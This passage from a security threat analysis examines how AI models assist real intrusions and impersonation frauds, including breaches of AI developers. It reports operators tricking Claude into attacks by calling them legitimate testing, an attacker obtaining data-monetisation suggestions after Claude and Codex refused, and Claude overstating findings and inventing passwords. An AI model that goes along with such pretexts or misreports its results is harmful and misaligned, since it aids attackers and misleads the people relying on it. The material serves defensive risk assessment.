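An update cannot always solve the problem. Access controls depend on cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove where it came from. Encryption protects a password on its way to a server. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website, a software update or a physical login key is genuine. Someone who could forge these signatures might get in without deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw.

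Mythos Preview found a flaw of roughly this kind in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that a user's device would accept as genuine. It affected only this library, and the developers have fixed it.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such a weakness is more fundamental than a flaw in one program because it can affect every program that uses the method, however well it is written. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum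 computers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the methods from their cryptography research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards, or said whether the weaknesses break them or only undermine some of their assumptions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the discovery could ever help someone get past a login. Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a standard encryption method, but these did not affect systems in use.

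The companies and the government appear to be taking the new findings seriously. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with their most critical systems.

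## Records of how real attackers get in

Several security firms publish yearly counts of how intruders first got into the organisations they attacked. The 2026 editions cover break-ins from 2025 or slightly earlier, before the AI models best at hacking existed, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what AI has changed. Reports on individual campaigns are more recent and give more detail about AI, but they are much less representative.

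### How intrusions began in 2025

The American telecoms company Verizon bases its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) on cases from its own investigators, other firms that respond to break-ins, law enforcement and industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers first got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent in the previous edition. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials, such as passwords, as the starting point for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

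The share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent. Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of this fall comes from Verizon now counting pretexting separately. Pretexting means deceiving someone with an invented story, such as by posing as a colleague.

Verizon's researchers think that organisations' growing failure to keep up with repairs explains more of the rise in software flaws than AI does, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The average time to repair a flaw grew by almost two weeks. Verizon also said that AI had in some cases cut the time attackers need to start using a newly published flaw from months to hours, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR*. The data can't easily separate these explanations, since slower repairs and faster exploits both lengthen the time a company is exposed.

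*M-Trends 2026* draws only on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, totalling more than 500,000 hours in 2025. Its overall percentages cover only the cases in which investigators could tell how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SecurityWeek gives separate figures for break-ins to cloud systems, which run on rented computers in another company's data centre.

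| How the attacker first got in | All investigations | Cloud investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Stolen credentials | At most 11% | 16% |

The table gives only an upper limit for stolen credentials overall because voice phishing ranked second, at 11 percent. Exploits have ranked first on Mandiant's list for six years in a row, starting well before AI models could write useful ones.

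Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* reports that email phishing fell from 14 percent in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025. This drop conflicts with the expectation that AI-written email would quickly show up in the records. Phone-based attacks grew, but this is poor evidence for voice cloning because the category includes ordinary human callers. SecurityWeek attributes the cloud cases largely to the criminal groups ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider.

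AI developers do much of their work on cloud systems, so the second column may be the better guide to their risks. But another Google dataset differs sharply from it. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, the share of break-ins that began with flaws in customers' software rose from 2.9 to 44.5 percent within 2025. The report also found that compromised identities, such as stolen logins, underpinned 83 percent of compromises. The last two percentages can overlap, because an intruder who enters through a flaw may then use a stolen login. The gap between 6 and 44.5 percent is harder to explain, but probably arises because the teams see cases from different groups of victims. All these figures are a poor basis for predicting how attackers will enter a particular company.

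The shares also can't measure AI's overall effect. If AI doubled the number of break-ins by every route, each route's share would stay the same. But Mandiant's investigators did assess AI's role directly in *M-Trends 2026*. They declined to call 2025 the year "where breaches were the direct result of AI", and they blamed human and systemic failures for the vast majority of successful intrusions.

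Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and the count includes flaws that people found without AI.

### Campaigns in which AI helped attackers get in

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. It looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote exploits and, once inside, collected passwords and data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting the weaknesses Claude had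 found.

Claude did most of the work of breaking in, but its operators were not beginners. They had built a system that ran many copies of Claude at once, and they had tricked Claude by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. A state-backed group already has people who can break into companies. AI gave this group extra labour, which let it pursue about 30 targets with little human effort.

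The campaign is also unusual because the number of targets is known. If "a handful" means four or five, the group got into 13 to 17 percent of them. The rate would probably have been higher if Anthropic had not discovered the campaign and banned the accounts.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down and which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude models have improved greatly since then, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

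A case from June 2026 is better evidence about skill, because the attacker had little of it. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that the attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it as a base. The friend copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine. The files included records of sessions with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, these sessions document break-ins at no fewer than 14 companies.

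The operation included writing exploits for flaws that were already public, so the attacker seems to have got in through a combination of AI and companies' failure to install patches. RAND's experts had given even OC1 amateurs a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with unpatched flaws, so it isn't very surprising that a low-skilled attacker got in somewhere. Getting into 14 companies is more impressive, but if the attacker tried whichever companies looked vulnerable, we can learn little from the case about the attacker's chances against a company chosen in advance.

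Claude and Codex refused some requests, but most of the refusals came after the break-ins, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The attacker eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, though the logs contain no confirmation that any of them worked. This fits Herley's point that criminals find it easier to get access than to turn it into cash.

Larger operations have also used AI, though its contribution is less clear. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports on an operation called Bissa scanner, which carried out more than 900 successful exploits with help from Claude Code. Researchers who examined its server described an organised effort to acquire access at scale. Ordinary scanning programs can also attack many machines, so the 900 successes cannot all be credited to Claude. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber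 Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes operators who used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to automate attacks. They breached government systems and also targeted financial firms.

In November 2026 Google reported an attack system that needed no human approval to break in. The system watches for patches to widely used software, works out which flaw each patch fixes, then writes and launches an exploit (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google's investigators found it on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The targets appeared to be French websites in media, entertainment and education. The investigators did not identify the operators. The system may have been an early trial, since it was described as a "pilot" in a comment in the files.

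Of all these cases, this one comes closest to AI gaining access by itself. A person set up the system and gave it a general goal, but the AI found the way in and used it. The attack depended on websites whose owners had not yet installed an available fix. Google said in September that it had not seen attackers run a fully automated system for finding and exploiting zero-days. The November discovery is consistent with that, because the system started from flaws that the software's makers had already fixed.

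There is less evidence of criminals using AI to find flaws that nobody has fixed. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a criminal group's zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to build, the first such case it had identified. Google caught the exploit before the group could use it on a large scale, as planned, so the case is evidence that the group had skill and intent, but not that it gained access to any systems.

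Attackers no longer have to build such systems themselves. Free AI tools for security testing can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics when something fails. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, on 13 November. Attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Google found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A well-monitored AI developer should therefore be a harder target for them than a neglected website, at least for now.

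### Campaigns in which AI took over after the break-in

In other well-known cases, the attacker used AI mainly after breaking in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder, probably seeking money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The intruder then combined an AI coding chatbot with a set of prepared instructions, and this system collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours, solving technical problems without human intervention. The Google Threat Intelligence Group published the case in September 2026.

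CyberInsider reports that Google saw nothing new in the hacking techniques, but its researchers were impressed by how quickly and independently the AI used them. The operator supplied the first access and must have had enough skill or luck to break into a cloud system. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another case from the same report, in which the attack began with an access token that someone else had exposed by mistake. An access token is a digital pass that works much like a password.

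In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42, the investigation team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an even more thorough break-in that it investigated. The attacker entered through a part of the victim's systems that was open to the internet. AI agents then mapped the internal network, collected passwords from the victim's code and gained full administrative control. The attack took less than ten hours. The agents also wrote the attacker an 80-page report on the victim's security weaknesses.

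Unit 42's account is not entirely consistent about who got in. Its opening summary says that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but its timeline says that the human attacker got in and the agents started work afterwards. The timeline is more specific, so this is best read as a case where AI sped up the work after entry. The attacker did not need a new zero-day or exceptional hacking skill, but did know how to organise a team of AI agents. The attacker also tried to create hidden ways back in by altering the victim company's code, but a control that blocks unapproved changes prevented this.

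Unit 42's investigators estimate that human teams would have needed about two weeks, but nobody had a human team run the same attack to check. A saving of even roughly that size could matter a great deal, because it gives defenders less time to react.

Mandiant's figures allow a rough estimate of how much speed helps an attacker avoid discovery. In 2025, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days. If the chance of discovery is the same every hour, an attacker who needs two weeks has a 50 percent chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs ten hours has a chance of 0.5^(10/336), or about 98 percent. If the AI agents' noise made the hourly rate of discovery ten times higher, the fast attacker's chance would still be about 81 percent. Real discoveries are not spread evenly, and extortionists often reveal themselves deliberately once they have finished. Still, the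 estimate shows why speed can make a foothold more valuable, even if it doesn't help an attacker gain one.

An attacker who works quickly after one break-in can also gain ways into other organisations. The thousands of credentials in Google's six-hour case belonged to third parties, so the attacker could try them elsewhere. CyberInsider describes a separate system, also found by Google, that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including logins for cloud and AI services. If someone later used one to enter another company, a breach report would probably list the cause as stolen credentials, even though AI had stolen them. A login for an AI service normally lets its holder use a model but not access its weights. But a credential stolen from an AI developer's supplier might let an attacker into the developer's systems, much as the heating contractor's connection did at Target.

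The thief and the later intruder may be different people. Access brokers sell footholds, and Mandiant also describes a growing pattern of one group breaking in and then passing its access to another, sometimes within 22 seconds. AI that helps the first group break into more systems could therefore make more access available even to attackers who never use AI themselves.

### Attacks that the records miss

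These sources only cover attacks that somebody noticed. Investigators learned about several of the AI campaigns because the attackers left files on servers that other people could read. Careful attackers make that mistake less often, so the published cases probably make AI users look clumsier than they are. The noisy tools that Google describes add to the problem, because an AI agent that attacks hundreds of websites is easier to find than a person who quietly asks a model for advice. Anthropic also cannot see what attackers do with models they run on their own computers.

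Evidence that an attacker used AI also varies in quality. The captured sessions with Claude and Codex are direct evidence. Unit 42 relied partly on what the attacker said during ransom negotiations, when attackers have an obvious reason to exaggerate their abilities. Its investigators did find supporting traces, including scripts they were confident AI had written. But an AI-written script does not prove that AI chose the target or found the way in.

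Most of the publishers also have a commercial interest in what they report. Palo Alto Networks uses its report to advertise a product against AI attacks, Google sells AI models and security services, and Anthropic's reports help it look vigilant. Verizon's partners for the 2026 edition of its report included Anthropic and several security vendors, according to Passwork. These interests give publishers a reason to choose dramatic cases over the many attacks in which AI made little difference. They do not make the cases false, and a company that admits criminals misuse its model also makes itself look bad.

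The largest gap in these records is failed attempts. The attacker in the captured logs succeeded against 14 companies. If the attacker tried 20, the success rate was 70 percent, which would alarm any company. If the attacker tried 20,000, the rate was 0.07 percent, and any one company had little to fear from a single attempt. Exploits also often fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

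## Reported cases of impersonation and false identity

Some attackers use AI to pose as a real person, such as an employee's boss, or as an invented one. The best-known cases ended with stolen money, and only some gave the attackers access to the victim's computers.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious, but joined a video meeting and saw what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. According to *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024), seeing them made the employee's doubts fade. Within about a week, the employee had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five local bank accounts.

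In the Arup fraud, everyone in the video meeting except the targeted employee was fake. Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’* that in earlier cases police had seen scammers use only one-on-one video calls. The fraudsters built the fakes from public video and audio of the people they were imitating, so they needed no material from inside Arup. Police told the news agency AFP that the recordings came from YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

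The meeting was also prerecorded. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the employee and the fraudster did not interact during it. The fake finance chief gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters then continued by instant message.

Two press details seem to conflict with the meeting having been prerecorded. RTTNews reported that the fake colleagues asked the employee to introduce himself, and The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* also mentioned one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff. The first detail is easy to explain, because a recording can include that request and a pause for the answer. It isn't clear whether the one-to-one calls were live. The group meeting shows that criminals could prepare convincing video in advance, but not that AI could hold a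 conversation as the finance chief.

An unexpected question could have exposed the recording. A police inspector told The Standard that fraudsters pose as bosses because subordinates tend not to interrupt them, and that they leave quickly so nobody can ask for details. This staging made up for the recording's inability to answer questions. Later fraudsters may not need it, since the automated caller that Figueiredo and colleagues tested in 2024 could already hold a conversation.

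Reports differ on whether police arrested anyone in the Arup case. RTTNews reported six arrests, but police told AFP they had made none. In its June reply, the government listed nine arrests in a different deepfake case and said only that the Arup investigation was continuing. The official accounts are more reliable, and RTTNews may have included arrests from other cases.

### When an employee's authority is enough

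Arup said that "none of our internal systems were compromised", according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, suggested calling the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" rather than a cyberattack. If Arup is right, the fraudsters never had access to its internal systems. They got the money through an employee who had the authority to send it.

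While the deception lasted, though, the fraudsters could draw on Arup's bank accounts almost as if they had the employee's job. An employee's authority can therefore provide narrow, temporary access. The fraudsters could do only what the employee was able and willing to do for them, and they lost that access when the employee checked with the UK head office, whereas malicious software on the employee's computer would have kept working.

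This kind of access is hard to detect with technical defences because a genuine employee logs in from their usual computer and makes payments they are authorised to make. A phishing-resistant login would not have helped, since the fraudsters never tried to log in.

Which employee makes a useful target depends on what the attacker wants. A finance employee can send money but normally has no authority over model weights, so the same trick would not help someone trying to steal the weights. An administrator who can reset passwords or approve a request to read the weights is a much better target. An attacker who deceived that administrator by posing as a senior researcher would get a working account and would no longer need anyone to keep believing the story.

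OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) describes attackers who used AI-generated messages and impersonations to compromise employees of Zerion, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets. They then used the employees' credentials and private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet, to steal about $100,000 from the company's own wallets. The entry is an AI-written summary with few details, so it is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

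Requiring a second person's approval limits what one deceived employee can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fake meeting has a 30 percent chance of deceiving any one person. If the attacker has to deceive two people independently, the chance falls to 9 percent. If both attend the same meeting, it may stay much closer to 30 percent, because each sees the other accept the instructions. The Standard reported that the fraudsters had told other Arup employees to attend as well. A second approver gives more protection by checking the request separately than by joining the call.

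### Attempts that failed

Fraudsters tried a very similar fraud on the advertising group WPP. TechInformed reports that they set up a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of WPP's chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with another senior executive. During the meeting they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of Read, and impersonated him in the chat window. They asked the executive to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details.

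WPP credited "the vigilance of our people, including the executive concerned", according to AdNews' *A fake WPP CEO calls a meeting and almost gets away* (2024). This doesn't explain what gave the fraudsters away, which might have been the voice, the unfamiliar WhatsApp account or the request itself. Setting up a business also takes longer than approving a payment, so the target has more time to consult somebody. We cannot tell which of these mattered most, so the different outcomes don't show that WPP's staff were better at spotting fakes than Arup's.

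In May 2024, fraudsters used the same method on an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong. According to the Hong Kong government, the fraudsters again posed as a UK finance chief, in a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The employee transferred almost HK$4 million. Hong Kong police had publicised the Arup case three months earlier, though the employee may not have heard of it.

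The government relayed police advice for such calls, which includes asking the other person to turn their head and testing them with questions. Either test should expose a recording. Both will become less reliable as live fakes improve, unlike calling back on a known number. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the Arup employee uncovered the fraud through a similar check, by contacting the head office. By then all 15 transfers had gone through. Contacting the head office before the first transfer would probably have saved the whole HK$200 million.

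The WPP attempt became public because The Guardian obtained a confidential internal email. Most companies that stop such an attempt probably never disclose it, so failed impersonations are as hard to count as failed intrusions.

### How common these frauds are

Hong Kong's police figures give a better idea of scale than individual cases. In 2023, the police began keeping a separate count of frauds that used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice). By the end of May 2024, they had received three reports, including Arup's. In the first five months of 2024 alone, they handled 13,097 reports of online fraud of all kinds (Lo, 2024).

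Two of the three deepfake cases fell within those five months. They made up about 0.015 percent of the reports, but their combined loss of roughly HK$204 million was about 9 percent of the HK$2.2 billion total. Their loss also equalled about a third of the increase in total losses from the same period of 2023, when the number of reports was almost the same. Scammers also used deepfakes in the largest fraud of the first nine months of 2025. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine* reports that they impersonated an acquaintance of the victim and redirected HK$145 million in digital assets.

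Deepfake fraud thus appears to be rare but occasionally very expensive. The police figures probably miss some cases, because a victim who never realises that a voice was artificial will report an ordinary fraud. Chen and Hu cite a much more alarming number from Sumsub, a company that verifies identities online and sells protection against deepfakes. Sumsub found ten times as many deepfake cases in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024 as a year before, but it may be counting attempts to get past online identity checks, most of which would never reach the police.

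The rarity of such cases is not very reassuring for AI developers. Imitating several executives takes preparation, so attackers have reason to save the method for victims with a great deal to lose. The Arup case shows that the method can work on an employee of a large company, but it is unclear whether the employee would have paid without the video, as victims of fake-boss emails did before deepfakes existed.

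### False job applicants

An attacker can also get into a company by being hired. The company then usually provides an account, a computer and colleagues who answer questions.

North Korea is the state most closely associated with this approach. Digital Money Box's *Binance Founder CZ Warns of North Korean Hackers* describes warnings that Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, posted in September 2025, just after the security research group SEAL published details of 60 fake worker profiles connected to North Korea. Zhao wrote that the hackers apply for real jobs, especially in software development, security and finance, and gain access to company systems once hired. The profiles are evidence that applicants used false identities on a fairly large scale, but they don't show how many were hired.

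Someone applying for a job under a false identity could use AI to create a photograph, change their face in a video interview or answer technical questions. Once hired, they could use it to do the work well enough to keep the job.

In a smaller case, the Hong Kong government reported that police arrested nine people in August 2023 on suspicion of stealing identities and using a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The case involved HK$200,000 over about ten months. A job interview lasts longer than a lender's online check and lets the interviewer ask follow-up questions, but both rely on the person on the screen being who they appear to be.

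RAND's experts gave smaller attackers low scores for placing a candidate. North Korea's false applicants are consistent with those scores because they have a state behind them. If small criminal groups began doing the same with AI, we would have reason to raise the scores. These groups would still need things that AI cannot easily provide, such as identity documents that pass a background check and an address where the employer can send a laptop.

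### The Binance theft

Zhao also warned about the reverse trick, in which hackers pose as employers and interview staff from other companies. Thirteen months later, on 29 October 2026, thieves who had used this trick stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that American agencies blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies responsibility.

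Binance published its own account on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length and uses letters instead of names for the three engineers whose computers the attackers broke into.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, on the wallet team, installed a tampered programming tool after clicking on a malicious advertisement | Knowledge of who did what on the team |
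| September | Engineer B downloaded an "assignment" from a fake employer onto a work computer | Control of B's computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used an internal AI tool through B's computer | Control of the computers of A and a third engineer, C |
| 29 October | The attackers used A's stolen credentials from C's computer | The ability to move money out of the wallets |

Unlike the Arup fraud, this deception gave the attackers a lasting foothold. B's computer did not give them direct access to the wallets, which only a limited number of engineers had, according to a person familiar with the theft quoted in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The attackers needed two more computers and several weeks to reach the wallets, and then emptied the first ones in four minutes.

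Binance had noticed the June infection, replaced A's computer and changed the credentials. By ordinary standards it had stopped the attack, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the team. Binance also said it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If this campaign was the 58th, Binance blocked 98 percent of the attacks and still suffered what may be the largest financial theft ever. The count is hard to interpret because Binance did not say how serious the other attempts were.

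Many people assumed that the attackers used AI. Zhao told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented as blaming AI for the theft. His remark is about hacking in general and gives no evidence about this case. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, says it is unclear whether AI produced the personal photos and videos that the fake recruiters shared to win B's trust. The second interview, with the fake company's "CEO", took place in a chat app, and Landymore describes it as a text conversation. If so, the attackers did not need to fake a face or a voice for it.

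In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI. The attackers used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity during Zoom calls, so playing down the attackers' use of AI does not obviously serve his business.

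Segal is probably right that a skilled group could have done all this without AI, but the attackers may still have used it to write the recruiters' messages or the malicious code, which Binance's security software failed to detect. Binance might have no way of knowing. The theft is therefore strong evidence that attackers can reach a company's most valuable assets through deception, but very weak evidence about how much AI helps. We can also learn little from it about what AI would do for an amateur, because American officials tie the group involved to a state.

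The internal AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, though public accounts do not explain exactly how they used it. Whoever controls a tool that can act on several employees' machines can use its access, much as the fraudsters at Arup used the finance employee's authority. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. AI developers whose own staff rely on such tools have the same weakness if an attacker can direct the tools from one compromised computer.

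Segal doubts that training would have prevented the theft, because real programming interviews also ask candidates to download and run unfamiliar code. Segal recommends running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, and never on a work computer. An employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview also has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting that they looked for another job. Segal has no information that anyone at Binance kept quiet for this reason, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

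## Break-ins at AI developers

### A break-in before AI was much help

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not inform outside authorities. The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, after two people described it anonymously to The New York Times. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI believed the intruder was one person with no ties to a foreign power.

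If OpenAI was right, one person got a foothold in a leading AI developer when AI models were of little use for hacking. This is only weak support for the argument that footholds were already easy to get, because the intruder may have been unusually skilled or lucky. Access to the forum was probably also more useful than access to a receptionist's laptop, since staff discussions can reveal research know-how.

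Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned the company that a later incident could seriously affect national security. Digital Trends reports that he raised the possibility that Chinese intelligence could get into the company's systems. OpenAI later dismissed him, but said that the memo containing this warning was not the reason.

The press first reported the break-in about fifteen months after OpenAI told its staff. Without the two anonymous sources, it might still be secret, so other break-ins at AI developers have probably not been made public.

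### How Hacktron reached OpenAI's code

In July 2026, security researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini got much further into OpenAI with the help of a model from its rival Anthropic. All three work for Hacktron, the company behind the Chrome exploit and the PostHog break-in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron as a small firm in India.

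*Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026) describes a break-in that started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. Claude helped the researchers exploit a flaw in how the forum handled images, which gave them control of the forum. A separate weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, the login that its services share, then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. One of these employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code. The researchers used that connection to propose a harmless change to the code, which proved that they had access, and then stopped without looking at anything confidential.

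Reports of the case put the work at less than 72 hours, the spending on the model at less than $3,000, and OpenAI's bounty at $6,500. Hacktron's own timeline supports the first figure. The researchers began examining the forum's image handling on 23 July and stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July, which is no more than about 69 hours, counting from the start of 23 July in India. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) places the events in June, but *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) places them in July, as Hacktron does.

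However, Hacktron had done a lot of preparation before those 72 hours. It had been looking for flaws at leading AI companies for a few months, and by July it understood OpenAI's services well. It had also studied Discourse before and knew that the main program was a difficult target. Someone starting from nothing would have needed longer, with or without Claude.

The $3,000 doesn't include the researchers' time. If all three worked eight hours a day for three days, their time would be worth $14,400 at the $200 an hour implied by the fuller estimate for Pedhapati's Chrome exploit. That is nearly five times the most they can have spent on the model. The attack would still have cost less than $20,000, a small fraction of the budget RAND assumes for an OC3 gang.

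### What Claude did, and what OpenAI did in response

Hacktron first used Claude Opus 4.8, which found a flaw in an open-source component that Discourse uses to process images. The researchers could not turn the flaw into an exploit that worked reliably against the forum's normal protections. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they had a working exploit overnight using the new model, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026).

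Real break-ins rarely allow such a direct comparison between two models, with the same team trying to exploit the same flaw about a day apart. This is only one comparison, and the researchers could apply everything they had learned with the older model when they used Opus 5. But it suggests that the release of Opus 5 turned a failed attempt to get into the forum into a successful one.

The component's developers had changed the faulty code about a year earlier, but had not documented the change as a security fix, and it had not reached the copy the forum used. A company that promptly installed every announced security update could therefore have remained exposed. An AI system that can compare old and new versions of a program is well suited to finding such gaps.

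OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side of the problem roughly 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, which is fast by ordinary standards. But the researchers needed at most ten and a half hours to get from the forum to the internal code, including the time they spent writing a report that a malicious intruder would not have sent.

On 1 September OpenAI paid the $6,500. It said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the award was for the weakness on OpenAI's side. The sum therefore doesn't measure what OpenAI thought the whole attack was worth. OpenAI has since raised its maximum reward for exceptional critical findings to about 26 times what Hacktron received (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

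OpenAI reasonably excluded a forum that another company hosts from security testing, since it could not authorize attacks on that company's servers. But a criminal would ignore the exclusion, and researchers who respected it would have left this way into OpenAI untested.

The researchers moved from the compromised forum into OpenAI employees' accounts without tricking the employees or asking anyone for a password. Phishing training would therefore not have helped, and a phishing-resistant login probably would not have either. As in the Binance theft, the researchers then gained further access through an employee's AI tool. The Express Tribune notes that such accounts could also connect to Slack and Outlook.

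The researchers did not get the weights, but the code was valuable in itself. According to Deutscher, people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Those could be worth a great deal to someone building a competing model, but anyone who wanted to run OpenAI's model would still need the weights.

Three outsiders used technical skill, some of it supplied by a model, to gain employees' access at a leading AI developer. This is strong evidence against the premise in its absolute form, that skill never produces access.

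### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours. The agents used flaws in other companies' business software, according to Europa Press's *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) reports that the agents found paths into the sales, human resources and IT systems, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

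AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives the most detailed account of Anthropic's reply. The data included meeting notes, Slack messages, and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also said that Cathedral had not accessed customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Герцен's *Стартап взломал Anthropic с помощью ИИ-агентов за 12 часов*, a Russian news report, adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme.

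Cathedral had good reasons to want publicity. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, connects the startup to DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting initiative once led by Musk, who has an AI business that competes with Anthropic. These interests matter less because Anthropic confirmed the break-in, despite the embarrassment. The 12-hour figure and the agents' share of the work are less well supported, since both come from Cathedral. Like Hacktron's 72 hours, the 12 hours may leave out a good deal of preparation by people.

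Even so, the agents got a foothold in Anthropic's systems, although Anthropic was monitoring them and noticed some of what the agents were doing. The laboratory tests didn't cover this situation, because the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no security staff watching them. Cathedral reported what it had found, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic would have stopped a malicious intruder before they got any further.

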